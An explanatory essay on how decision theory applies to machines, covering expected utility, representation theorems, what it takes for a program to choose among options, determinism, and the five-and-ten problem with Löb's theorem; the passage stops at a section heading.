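# When does a program choose? Implementing a decision theory, and whether reinforcement learners do it

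## What does a decision theory tell a machine to do?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. Its central rule is to take the action whose outcomes are best on average, weighted by how likely they are. The philosophers, economists and statisticians who worked out the rule mostly had people in mind, such as a gambler, a buyer of insurance, or a cook wondering whether the sixth egg is rotten. Engineers have since built the rule into machines. But a program can produce exactly the action the rule recommends without following the rule. This raises the question of what following the rule would involve, which is easy to overlook when the agent is a person.

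### Actions, states and outcomes

A standard decision problem consists of actions, states and outcomes. Actions are the things the agent can do, and states are facts outside its control that affect the result. An action and a state together determine the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when it might rain. The actions are taking the umbrella and leaving it, the states are rain and no rain, and the possible outcomes are getting wet, staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and staying dry with both hands free.

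Each outcome also has a utility, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

where P stands for probability, U for utility, and Σ for adding up the products over all the possible outcomes. The recommended action is the one with the highest total, or any of the highest if several tie. Theories differ on how to read "given a": on the causal reading it concerns what the action would bring about, on the evidential reading what one should expect on learning that the agent has taken it. In the cases below the two readings give the same numbers.

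Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to room A, which is worth 10, and the right door leads to room B, which is worth 4. If both doors always open, going left has an expected utility of 10 and going right has an expected utility of 4, so the robot should go left.

Now suppose the left door has a faulty latch and opens only half the time. A robot that finds the door shut gets nothing, which is worth 0.

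| | Left door opens (probability 0.5) | Left door stays shut (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | room A: 10 | nothing: 0 |
| Go right | room B: 4 | room B: 4 |

Going left is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and going right is still worth 4, so left is still the better action. The two are worth the same when the left door has a 0.4 probability of opening, and below that the robot should go right.

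The utilities have to carry more information than a ranking. If the utility of room B rises from 4 to 6, the outcomes keep the same order (room A, then room B, then nothing), but going right now beats going left by 6 to 5. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the advice. For example, doubling the original utilities and adding 1 gives 21, 9 and 1 for the outcomes, and left still beats right, by 11 to 9. The zero point and the size of the unit are therefore arbitrary, much as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter.

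No single trip through the left door yields 5, but over a thousand trips a robot that goes left will very probably collect close to 5 per trip, against 4 for a robot that goes right. That is a fair argument for choosing by the average if the robot makes the trip a thousand times. The argument is weaker for choices people make only once or twice, such as a career or a marriage, and it assumes that one trial does not affect the next. Decision theorists have therefore relied more on a different defence, which starts from consistency among preferences.

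### Judging an action and producing one

The formula can serve as a standard for judging actions, a procedure that a system runs, or a description that fits a system's behaviour. People who disagree about whether a machine "maximises expected utility" are often talking about different uses of the formula.

Most philosophers present decision theory as a standard for assessing choices. In *Decision Theory*, Joyce (2005) explicitly treats expected utility as a way to assess what decision procedures produce, not as a procedure itself. A rational agent need not see itself as maximising anything, or even have the concept. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise says that the principle determines which acts an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires, but not the internal process by which it chooses them.

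It follows that a system can meet the standard without ever computing it. Take a robot whose motors simply turn it left. It contains no number for room A and no estimate of how reliable the latch is, and in both versions of the two-door problem it does what the formula recommends. If the latch gets worse and the door opens only three times in ten, the same robot with the same wiring does the wrong thing, since left is now worth 3. All that changed was the door. (There is a wrinkle here. On the usual subjective version of the theory, the probabilities and utilities are the agent's own, and a robot wired to turn left may not have any. The numbers by which one judges it then have to come from somebody else, such as its designer.)

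Calculating can even leave an agent worse off. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a choice between turning left, turning right, and sitting down to compute which of the two is better. Suppose the robot with the faulty latch faces this choice, and computing uses time and battery worth 1 unit. Computing first and then going left yields 5 − 1 = 4, whereas just going left yields 5. Similarly, a musician who stopped to evaluate every possible next note would ruin the performance. Habits, plans and rules of thumb can be dependable ways of doing what the formula recommends with little time or effort, and on this view a good agent will often use them.

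It is puzzling how an agent could consistently choose the best action without calculating anything, except by luck. Part of the textbook's answer is that the theory's ideal agent is already certain of everything its evidence entails, so it has nothing left to calculate. That doesn't help an engineer, whose machine needs time and memory for every inference.

Engineers who want a machine to handle situations nobody has worked out in advance have good reason to treat the formula as a procedure. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, describes classical decision theory as an account of how an agent should go about deciding, not just a test of the result. In his version, the agent needs a set of alternative actions, a set of possible outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each action, and a utility for each outcome.

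*One-Off Decisions*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, gives an example of such a procedure. A delivery robot can take a short way, with a 0.2 probability of falling down the stairs, or a long way, with a probability of 0.01. It can also wear pads, which add weight and limit the damage from a fall without making one less likely. The program holds one table of accident probabilities and another of utilities, running from 0 for an unpadded fall on the long way to 100 for a quick, unpadded, safe arrival. For each combination of route and padding, it multiplies the utilities with and without an accident by their probabilities and adds the two products. The total for the short way with pads is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. The other totals are 80.6 for the short way without pads, 79.2 for the long way without pads, and 74.55 for the long way with pads. The program then finds the largest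 of the four totals and returns the combination that produced it. Every term in the formula corresponds to something identifiable in the machine, and the comparison takes place at a definite step.

In computer science, a policy is the rule, stored or computed, that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. "Wear pads and take the short way" and "go left" are both very small policies. A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what follows from its actions. The delivery robot's table of accident probabilities is a small world model. The robot with its motors wired to the left has a policy but no world model.

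The procedure is hard to scale up. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a robot with opinions and goals about just fifty independent yes-or-no matters. Since the probability of a combination does not in general follow from the probabilities of its parts, the robot's designer would have to store a probability and a utility for each of the 2^50 ways things could be, or about two quadrillion numbers. Programmers reduce this number with simplifying assumptions. With a hundred possible states at each moment, there are a hundred billion billion possible histories ten steps long, but if each state depends only on the one before it, fewer than a million numbers are enough. Even then the programs usually have to approximate, for instance by looking only a few steps ahead. Pollock argued that for whole plans, as opposed to single actions, an optimal choice is not even well defined outside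 toy examples. A definition of running the theory as a procedure should therefore not require an exact evaluation of everything the system could do, or no system of any size will meet it.

A system can also get its policy from experience. A reinforcement learner changes its policy in response to a numerical reward, so as to get more of it. If it repeatedly chooses between the two doors and receives a reward of 10, 4 or 0 depending on where it ends up, then after enough trips it will usually settle on the left door. An observer who sees only that it keeps choosing the left door cannot tell whether it now predicts where the doors lead.

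### What the representation theorems prove

That observer could still describe the learner as maximising expected utility, and economists have long used the theory this way. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes the classic statement, published by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage in 1948. They claimed only that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and the one test they accepted was whether this hypothesis predicted decisions well enough. They anticipated the objection that nobody consults a utility curve before buying insurance, and considered it irrelevant, as it would be if psychologists found no trace of the calculation.

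What gives this "as if" its precision is a family of mathematical results called representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of them in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles that yield various prizes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out four conditions on such preferences:

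- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: when two lotteries share a component with the same probability, that component makes no difference to which of them the agent prefers.

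Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences meet these conditions if and only if one can assign utilities to the prizes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The assignment is unique apart from the stretching and shifting described above.

The proof comes with a method for finding the numbers. We set room A at 10 and an empty corridor at 0. We then offer the robot a choice between room B for certain and a gamble between room A and the corridor, and adjust the odds until it is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 0.4 chance of room A, room B is worth 4.

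Savage's theorem of 1954 does not assume known probabilities. The agent now ranks acts, which yield different outcomes in different states of the world, and Savage's longer list of conditions guarantees both a utility function and a single probability function for the states. Preferences between bets reveal beliefs: an agent that would rather bet on the left door opening than on it staying shut, for the same prize, must in effect treat opening as more likely. But the agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that brings bliss to everyone even in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race. A robot that has only ever picked between two doors reveals almost none of these preferences. Its going left is equally consistent with a door that opens half the time and a room B worth 4, and with a door that opens nine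 times in ten and a room B worth 8.

The conditions rule out some patterns of choice that people actually show. In a case that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Both options pay $2,400 on those 66 tickets. If both pay nothing on them instead, many of the same people switch to the gamble. The switch violates independence, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility.

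Each theorem starts from a pattern of preferences and derives numbers that fit it, and the proof doesn't depend on the mechanism that produced the preferences. Some philosophers have wanted to add the premise that an agent really has the probabilities and utilities it can be represented as having. The objection is that the same preferences can also be represented in other ways. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak cites Lyle Zynda's example of an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and who does not maximise expected utility relative to them, but whose preferences match those of an expected utility maximiser. Savage's uniqueness result does not answer the objection, because it holds only among representations that combine probability and utility in the standard way. A commenter on the *Expected utility agent* page of Arbital, an online reference site, warns against sliding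 from "can be viewed as" to "is", and adds that the theorems have no content where there is no uncertainty. In the first version of the two-door problem, for example, both doors always open, so any numbers that put room A above room B will fit a robot that goes left.

Philosophers disagree about whether to treat utilities as real features of a mind. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that utilities should be psychologically real if the aim is to describe how agents choose, but that normative work needs the reading on which they merely represent preferences. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends a behavioural reading of preference even for those who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires. The dispute matters less for machines. If utilities only summarise choices, we learn nothing about a robot's workings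 by finding a utility function that fits its choices. Even if utilities are real internal quantities, the theorems do not establish that the robot has them.

Suppose three robots at the start point all turn left. One was wired to do so, another has the habit from past rewards, and the third calculates 5 for the left door and 4 for the right and acts on the comparison. All three meet the standard, and the same "as if" description fits them all. Only the third clearly uses the formula as a procedure, and we can tell only because the example describes its insides. Real machines don't come with such a description, so we need to say what a system must do to implement the theory as a procedure.

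## What must happen inside a program for it to choose?

The simplest proposal turns each part of the expected utility formula into something the machine has to do. A system chooses if it represents several options, predicts the effects of each, scores them, and acts on the best because it scored best. We can call this the choice criterion. An option, in this sense, is an action that the system represents as available while it decides. A program that meets the criterion looks like this:

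```
options = list_options(situation)
for each option in options:
    outcomes = predict(situation, option)
    score[option] = average value of outcomes, weighted by probability
best = the option with the highest score
perform(best)
```

When the calculating robot from the two-door problem runs this program, it lists "go left" and "go right" and scores them 5 and 4, as before. The last line then sends "go left" to the motors.

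The last line meets the "because" part of the criterion by making the robot's action depend on the scores. Suppose a programmer replaces `perform(best)` with `perform("go left")`. The robot still computes 5 and 4, and it still does what scored best. But if the latch gets worse and the score for going left falls to 3, the program stores "go right" as the best option and drives left anyway. The scores no longer influence the motors, so the altered program fails the criterion even when its action is the one that scored best.

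A machine with limited time and memory can meet the criterion, because it needs several options but not every possible one, and its predictions can be inexact.

### Versions of the criterion

Several people have arrived at nearly the same proposal, and the small differences between their versions matter for the hard cases.

In 2009, Anna Salamon described a "could/would/should algorithm", which considers a list of alternatives, estimates the payoff it "would" get "if" it took each one, and takes the one with the highest expected payoff. She thought that humans, some other animals, and many game-playing and scheduling programs have roughly this structure. Her definition mentions payoffs but not outcomes, so a program that stored only a number for each door, with no record of what lies behind it, would arguably qualify.

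The artificial intelligence researcher Gary Drescher does require outcomes. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) described choice as the process of selecting an action by how desirable things would be if the agent took it. A choice machine is a machine that runs this process. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 interview with Reason, the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained Drescher's contrast between choice machines and situation-action machines. A situation-action machine follows stored rules of the form "in situation X, do A". Dennett compared it to a person who carries a list in their wallet, looks up each important decision on it, and does what it says without knowing why. A choice machine instead works out what each action would probably lead to, and selects by how much it values the results. The program with only a number for each door does not work out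 what its actions would lead to.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, put the idea into logical notation. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divided the mechanism in two. One part computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the other decides which action is preferable and does it. For two actions a1 and a2 in a situation s, his rule amounts to

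Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise

where Result(a, s) is the situation that follows from doing a in s. His example is "greedy John", who can do something that leaves him with $2 million or something that leaves him with $1 million. Greedy John prefers more wealth to less, so it follows that he does the first. The resulting situations are not complete states of the world, only the approximate situations that the agent uses in making its decisions.

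This rule only requires the actor to compare outcomes, not to assign a number to how good each one is. McCarthy remarked that probabilistic results would not change anything essential, though greedy John would then need preferences among gambles and not just among sums of money. He also considered a looser rule, in which the actor simply prefers one action to another. He doubted it because he could not see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between the situations they lead to. Drescher agrees with him on this point, and the choice criterion adopts their view.

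Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) set more demanding conditions for being an agent in a physics paper, *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. An agent, in their sense, must be able to build a world model, work out from that model what each of its possible actions would probably lead to, and dependably carry out whichever one has the highest expected utility. Their example is someone who weighs the exercise of walking to campus against the risk of rain, then compares walking with taking the bus.

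On their account, the agent copies its world model for each action and runs the action in the copy. Ordinary computers copy data so easily that nobody thinks of copying as a requirement. But no physical process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, and this is a large part of their argument that a purely quantum system could not be an agent. For ordinary machines, the harder requirement is that the agent create its world model. The delivery robot whose programmer typed in a table of accident probabilities did not create its world model, so it would seem to fail the first condition, although it meets the conditions set by Salamon, Drescher and McCarthy.

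*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) identifies a single essential property of agency, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, meaning models of what would happen if one took an action, whether or not one takes it. Because this property requires only prediction, a robot that simulated both doors in detail and then tossed a coin would also have it. That may be acceptable in a definition of agency, but such a robot is not following decision theory, so the criterion must still include scoring and selection.

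### From a river to a chess program

Salamon named rivers and thermostats as things that bring about particular changes in the world without any explicit model of what they could do. A river fails at the first step. Gravity and the shape of the bed move the water at each point, and nothing in the river represents the valley it did not flow into. A surveyor could work out how the water would run down either of two valleys, but then the options are in the surveyor's notebook. (Some critics reply that one can read options into anything, even a pebble, which is a problem for a later section.)

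A thermostat is a harder case because it has two outputs and something like a goal. It turns the heating on if the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. It compares the measured temperature with the set point, but doesn't compare the temperatures the room would reach with the heating on and with it off. It therefore also fails at the first step, because it never represents both outputs as available.

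An engineer could build a thermostat that meets the criterion, since a choice machine can be very small. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 19.8, and the radiators are still hot. An ordinary thermostat would turn the heating on. This one predicts that in half an hour the room will be at 21 degrees with the heating on and 20.1 with it off, and it leaves the heating off because 20.1 is closer to 20. It lists two options, predicts a temperature for each, scores them by their distance from the set point, and acts on the result.

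A program can compare things without comparing options. Take a program that sorts the list 7, 3, 5 by swapping neighbours whenever the left one is larger. It compares 7 with 3 and swaps them, then compares 7 with 5 and swaps those. It is comparing the items on the list, not the actions it could take. A choice machine could produce the same output, but more slowly. Before each step, it would count how many pairs would be out of order if it swapped and if it didn't, then do whichever left fewer. With 7, 3, 5, leaving the first two items alone leaves two pairs out of order and swapping them leaves one, so it would swap them.

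Only some schedulers choose. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, mentions systems that reassign airport gates after an incident. A program that sends each arriving plane to the first free gate follows a rule and fails at the first step. A program that generates several complete assignments, estimates the delays each would produce, and implements the one with the least delay passes every step. If it only displays that assignment for a human controller to approve, it does everything except the last step. It is then more natural to say that the controller chooses with the program's help, or that the two together make up the system that chooses.

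The standard example of a program that passes is a chess program. McCarthy (2000) described the usual kind, which lists the moves available in a position, tries each in turn to get a score, and plays the one with the highest score, or perhaps the first one good enough for some purpose. The program uses the rules of chess to predict the board after a move, and it typically looks further ahead, at the opponent's possible replies and its own replies to those. For this reason McCarthy ascribed "a little free will" to the program and none to an automobile. He also noted that a human player, unlike the program, compares the consequences of two moves in detail, not just their scores, and can think about the set of moves as a whole, for instance by noticing that a position is "cramped" because few of the moves in it avoid disaster.

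Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence arranges agents in a similar order. Adlam and colleagues summarise its classification, which has four rungs if we leave out agents that learn:

| Kind of agent | How it selects an action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | fixed rules applied to what it senses now | a thermostat |
| Model-based reflex | fixed rules, plus a record of things it cannot sense now | a robot vacuum that remembers where it has cleaned |
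| Goal-based | checks whether possible actions would achieve a goal | a robot taxi that looks for a route that arrives on time |
| Utility-based | scores the possible outcomes and takes the best action | a robot taxi that weighs time, cost and comfort |

The vacuum with a memory has an internal model but still doesn't choose. It records which parts of the floor are clean, but never uses that record to work out what would happen if it turned left. The prediction step requires a world model, and a record of how things are is not enough to count as one.

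Adlam and colleagues place their own conception of agency on the top rung, but the goal-based taxi also meets the choice criterion. That taxi takes the first route it finds that gets the passenger there on time. If the only scores are 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, no other route can score higher, so the taxi is still choosing the best. Moving from goals to utilities only makes the scores finer, so the important break is in the middle of the ladder, between agents that apply rules and agents that look at where their actions lead.

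McCarthy believed that almost all animals are on the lower rungs. A species that evolves a blink reflex suffers fewer eye injuries, but blinking is not a choice. An animal would be choosing if it decided whether to push through some bushes by weighing the advantages against the danger of a twig in the eye. McCarthy expected that a frog with two flies in reach just reacts to what it sees. But part of the frog's brain might respond to the taste of a fly in its mouth and also become weakly active when the frog merely sees a fly. If that part became active for each of the two flies in turn, and the frog then consistently took the better-tasting one, he would conclude that the frog imagines both outcomes and picks between them.

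McCarthy proposed an experiment for apes that relies on behaviour alone. An ape moves a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize bounces down through six baffles, each set to deflect it one way or the other, and ends up with the ape or with a rival. The ape can see how the baffles are set, and there are 64 possible combinations. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it would be reasonable to conclude that it can follow the bounces in its head. That conclusion may be premature, because the ape might have found a shortcut. If the lowest baffle alone determined where the prize came out, for instance, a simple rule would be enough. Still, the proposal shows that the choice criterion is a claim about mechanism, and that evidence can count for or against it.

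### Made-up options and made-up payoffs

Salamon noted, as a difficulty for her own definition, that one can build a could/would/should algorithm around any made-up list of actions and payoffs. Suppose a programmer rolls dice and gives the two-door robot the table "go left: 7, go right: 3, become invisible: 2". The program runs through the list, reads off the numbers, finds the highest and turns left. Every line of the pseudocode seems to correspond to something in the machine, but it is hard to believe that this robot weighs up the doors.

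The labels for the actions are the easier part. "Go left" refers to going left because selecting it makes the motors turn the robot left. If someone crossed the wires so that selecting it turned the robot right, the label would be wrong, whatever words it used. A label such as "become invisible" doesn't refer to any action the robot can take, because it isn't connected to anything.

The requirement on payoffs is harder to state. Accuracy is neither sufficient nor necessary. A programmer could work out the correct scores of 5 and 4 on paper and type them in, but then the programmer did the predicting and the program only stores the result. A robot whose world model gives the latch a 0.9 chance of opening, when the true chance is 0.5, is still predicting, though inaccurately. People often choose on the basis of false beliefs too.

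A better requirement is that the system derive the score from something inside it that represents the outcome. Suppose a fire reduces room A's value from 10 to 2. In a robot that stores where the doors lead separately from what the rooms are worth, only one number has to change. The score for going left drops to 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot goes right. In the robot with the typed-in totals, nothing connects the 5 to room A, so somebody has to redo the calculation and enter the result.

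The stored 0.5 must also be connected to how the actual latch behaves, or it is arbitrary. The robot or its designer might have tried the door many times. Adlam and colleagues' first condition requires the system to make this connection itself, by building its model from information from its surroundings. That seems too strict. A chess program gets the rules from its programmer and never revises them, yet it predicts exactly what the board will look like after a move. So a designer can supply the world model. But if the designer also converts the outcomes into scores, as with the typed-in totals, the program has little left to choose.

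This deals with the made-up payoffs, but not with Salamon's wider puzzle of why systems of this form should be so useful. Drescher's answer is that an agent that correctly anticipates what would follow from its actions will achieve its goals better than one that acts at random or one that sees no point in doing anything. This is true, but random and fatalistic agents are easy to outperform. The robot with its motors wired to the left is neither, and it does as well as the robot that calculates until the doors or the values of the rooms change.

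### Where the list of options comes from

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but outside games someone or something has to list the options. A robot in front of two doors could also reverse, spin on the spot or stop at any point along the way, and a programmer picked "go left" and "go right" from these possibilities.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) proposes conditions that a good list of options should meet. The Ability condition is that an agent must be able to make each option on the list true. If "lift off into the sky" were on the robot's list, it might get the highest score, and decision theory would then recommend something the robot cannot do. The Cover condition is that whatever the agent can bring about, some option on the list must lead to it. A list that contained only "go left" would fail this condition for a robot that can also go right.

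The options must also not contain information that the agent lacks. Schwarz's example is a blueberry that, for all you know, might be a poisonous tutsan berry. If the option on your list is "eat a blueberry", the calculation leaves out the risk of poisoning, and the option can look excellent even when you are nearly sure that the berry is poisonous. Similarly, suppose room B is worth 6 to the robot, so going right beats going left by 6 to 5. If the programmer lists the left option as "go through the open left door", its score is 10, and the robot turns left towards a door that is shut half the time.

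A program can meet the choice criterion even if its list of options is inaccurate or incomplete. A robot that represents "go left" and "go right" as available is choosing between them even if a broken wheel makes right turns impossible. It may choose badly, or choose something that fails to happen. A programmer can supply the list, though one who leaves an option off has made part of the choice in advance. McCarthy observed that people, too, usually decide among a pruned set of actions, without the obviously bad ones, and that someone asked about a pruned action may answer, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't."

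That answer uses the word "can" in two senses, and McCarthy tries to define one of them exactly in a 2000 paper. He treats the world as a set of connected machines that send signals to one another. To find out what one machine can do, he disconnects its outputs and puts an outside controller in its place. The machine can bring about whatever the controller could bring about by some sequence of signals. On this definition, the robot can go right if an operator with a remote control could steer it to the right. What a machine can do then depends on its place in the world and not on its inner workings. A machine may therefore be able to do something even though it won't do it.

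What a person can do depends on where one makes the cut. If the controller takes over the movements of your joints, you can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would do it. If it takes over the nerve signals to your muscles, you can't do that, but you can ride a unicycle, even if you never learned. If it takes over only your decisions, you can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because you don't know it. McCarthy thought there is no single best place to cut, since we use all of these notions of "can" for different purposes.

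For Schwarz, an act is available to an agent, roughly, if some variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that brings the act about. Whether you turn left or right at a junction on a hike depends on your beliefs and desires, but if you fall out of a helicopter, you will hit the ground whatever you believe or want. Going right is available to the calculating robot because it would have gone right if its stored probability for the latch had been 0.3. The robot with its motors wired to the left has no stored probabilities or utilities to vary, so in this sense it has no alternative to going left.

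### Isn't the output already fixed?

The most familiar objection is that a computer cannot choose, because its program and input already settle what it will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines determinism, to a first approximation, as the thesis that the laws of nature are all-encompassing and not probabilistic. An ordinary program is deterministic in this way, whether or not our universe is. Given the numbers for the latch and the rooms, the robot was going to turn left before it started to calculate, so according to the objection the calculation makes no difference to what it does.

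Drescher answers with a simulated world that is clearly deterministic, because the program specifies everything that will ever happen in it. An agent in this world stands with fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It values the fruit and disvalues the fall, so it moves right. All of this was settled when the simulation began, but the agent still selected its action based on what would follow from it. Drescher holds that choice simply is this kind of computation. He argues that the agent really chooses even though the outcome was determined, just as a machine really adds up a list of numbers even though the total was determined.

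The agent avoids going over the cliff partly because it calculates what would happen if it moved left. Dennett made the same point to Reason magazine by distinguishing determinism from fatalism, the belief that something will happen no matter what you do. If someone throws a baseball at your head and you see it coming and duck, the ball misses because you ducked, and this is true even if physics determined both the throw and the ducking.

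The objector can grant this and still insist that the agent never *could* have gone left. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the word "could" by starting from a simple planning program that marks some states of the world as "reachable". The program has to count its own basic actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. It then marks the states those actions would lead to. If you can throw a rock, and throwing it would break a window, then you can break the window. Yudkowsky suggests that the feeling of being able to do something is what it is like to be a mind that runs such a search. In the two-door problem, the robot marks both room A and room B as reachable, although it will enter only one of them.

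A mark of this kind can be mistaken, since a planner with a broken arm may still treat the rock as something it can throw. Yudkowsky's "could" therefore describes what seems possible from inside the search, while McCarthy's remote control describes what the machine is actually in a position to bring about. The two are compatible. McCarthy argued that a program that decides by reasoning has not computed in advance what it will do, so it is appropriate for it to treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. To rule out every action it was not going to take, the program would have to know the result of its deliberation before it deliberated.

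This account will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a real choice requires more than one physically possible future. That disagreement is about what counts as a choice, and it comes up again when we ask whether choosing takes more than scoring options. But randomness alone would not make the robot better qualify as choosing. If it rolled dice to pick its door, it would have two possible futures, but the scores would play no part in the selection. McCarthy agreed with those who say that randomness makes no difference, and Adlam and colleagues allow an agent's selection to be deterministic or partly random, but not entirely random.

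The comparison with addition doesn't explain how the robot can score "go right" when it isn't going to go right. When a machine adds, it has all the numbers it works on, but the robot has to work out the result of something that will not happen. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, starts from this difficulty. It considers a deterministic procedure that is going to select exactly one action, and examines what "would happen" if the procedure selected another.

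## How can a program evaluate an action it will not take?

The calculating robot scores "go right" by looking up where the right door leads and what room B is worth. Its world model contains two doors, a latch and two rooms, but not the robot itself, so supposing that the robot goes right contradicts nothing in the model, even though its program is about to send it left. The line `predict(situation, option)` accepts any option on the list, including those the robot will not take.

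*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this arrangement with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function that turns button presses into pictures on a screen. Alexei is outside the game, so he can ask what any sequence of presses would do. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she acts on. A full description of that world already includes what she will do, so her action is not a separate input that she can vary.

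A robot is in Emmy's position if its world model includes its own program. Suppose the program determines that the robot will go left, and the robot can read the program. When the robot considers what would happen if it went right, it is considering an action that its own code rules out. Salamon listed this among her puzzles about choice. The robot needs a meaning for "if I take the other action" that fits the rest of its world model and doesn't lead it to predict a breakdown in the laws of physics.

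McCarthy's point that a program doesn't know its decision in advance permits the robot to consider going right. But it doesn't tell the robot what to infer from going right, and it no longer applies if the robot can work out its action ahead of time. Demski and Garrabrant point to the usual definition of conditional probability:

P(B given A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

If the robot is certain that it won't go right, P(go right) is 0, and the probability of reaching room B given that it goes right is 0/0, which is undefined.

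A robot that can predict its own action still needs to compare the rooms. Suppose it followed the rule "do whatever I predict I will do". If it predicted that it would go left, it would go left, and any other prediction would come true in the same way, whatever the rooms are worth. Similarly, a calculator with the instruction "for 2 + 2, display whatever you are going to display" could display 4 or 7 and comply either way. The rule gives the robot no reason to prefer one door to the other, so it isn't a decision rule. People who have made up their minds can often predict what they will do, but they base that prediction on their decision.

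### The five-and-ten problem

Self-prediction can do damage even in a program that does compare its options. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent, A, that reasons entirely by proof. It has access to its own source code and to that of its small universe, U, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent works roughly like this, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

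```
search for a proof, up to some large limit, of a sentence of the form
    "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
if the search finds one where x is greater than y: take the 5
otherwise: take the 10
```

If the limit on the proof search is high enough, the agent takes the five, even though the ten is worth more. It does so because the search proves the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0", which we can call P.

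In formal logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Whenever X is false, the whole conditional is true, whatever Y says. With that in mind, the agent can reason about its own code as follows:

1. Suppose a proof of P exists. Then the search succeeds and the agent takes the five.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten, so "A = 10" is false and the second half of P is true as well.
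4. So if P is provable, P is true.

This seems harmless, because it leaves open whether P is provable. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, closes the gap. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

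□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, which is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then the system can prove both "if S is provable, then P" and "S is provable", so it can prove P. So if S is provable, P is provable. By assumption, the system can prove "if P is provable, then P", so it can also prove "if S is provable, then P". This is equivalent to S, so the system can prove S. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and P follows.

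*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is a contradiction, "if P is provable, then P" means that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

In the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem turns step 4 into a proof of P. The agent finds the proof, concludes that it would get nothing by taking the ten, and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent has made no logical error, since P is true, but the second half of P is true only because the agent takes the five. More thinking doesn't help, because it only confirms P.

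A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the argument conflates "P is provable" with "the agent finds a proof in its particular search". The basic theorem does leave this gap, since it sets no limit on the length of the proof. But bounded versions of the theorem cover programs with a limited search. *Math for AI safety* mentions one when discussing two programs that read each other's code, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Once the search limit is high enough, both cooperate because of a self-supporting proof much like the one that costs our agent $5. So the objection shows only that an agent with a short search is safe.

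The agent's default also matters. It takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise, an asymmetry that Demski and Garrabrant admit is a slight cheat. An agent could instead look for any proof that settles both payoffs, and take whichever note does better. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the true payoffs are very easy to prove here. But if the universe computed the same payoffs through a long and complicated calculation, the proof of the true payoffs would be longer. The spurious proof would hardly lengthen, so the agent would find it first.

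People don't get stuck like this. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might, if pressed, give a strange reason they would take the $5, such as having gone blind. This does no harm, because the strange reason concerns the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that we don't know how to say what an action would lead to, even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger amount. They don't expect future intelligent machines to lose money this way.

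### Repairs and their costs

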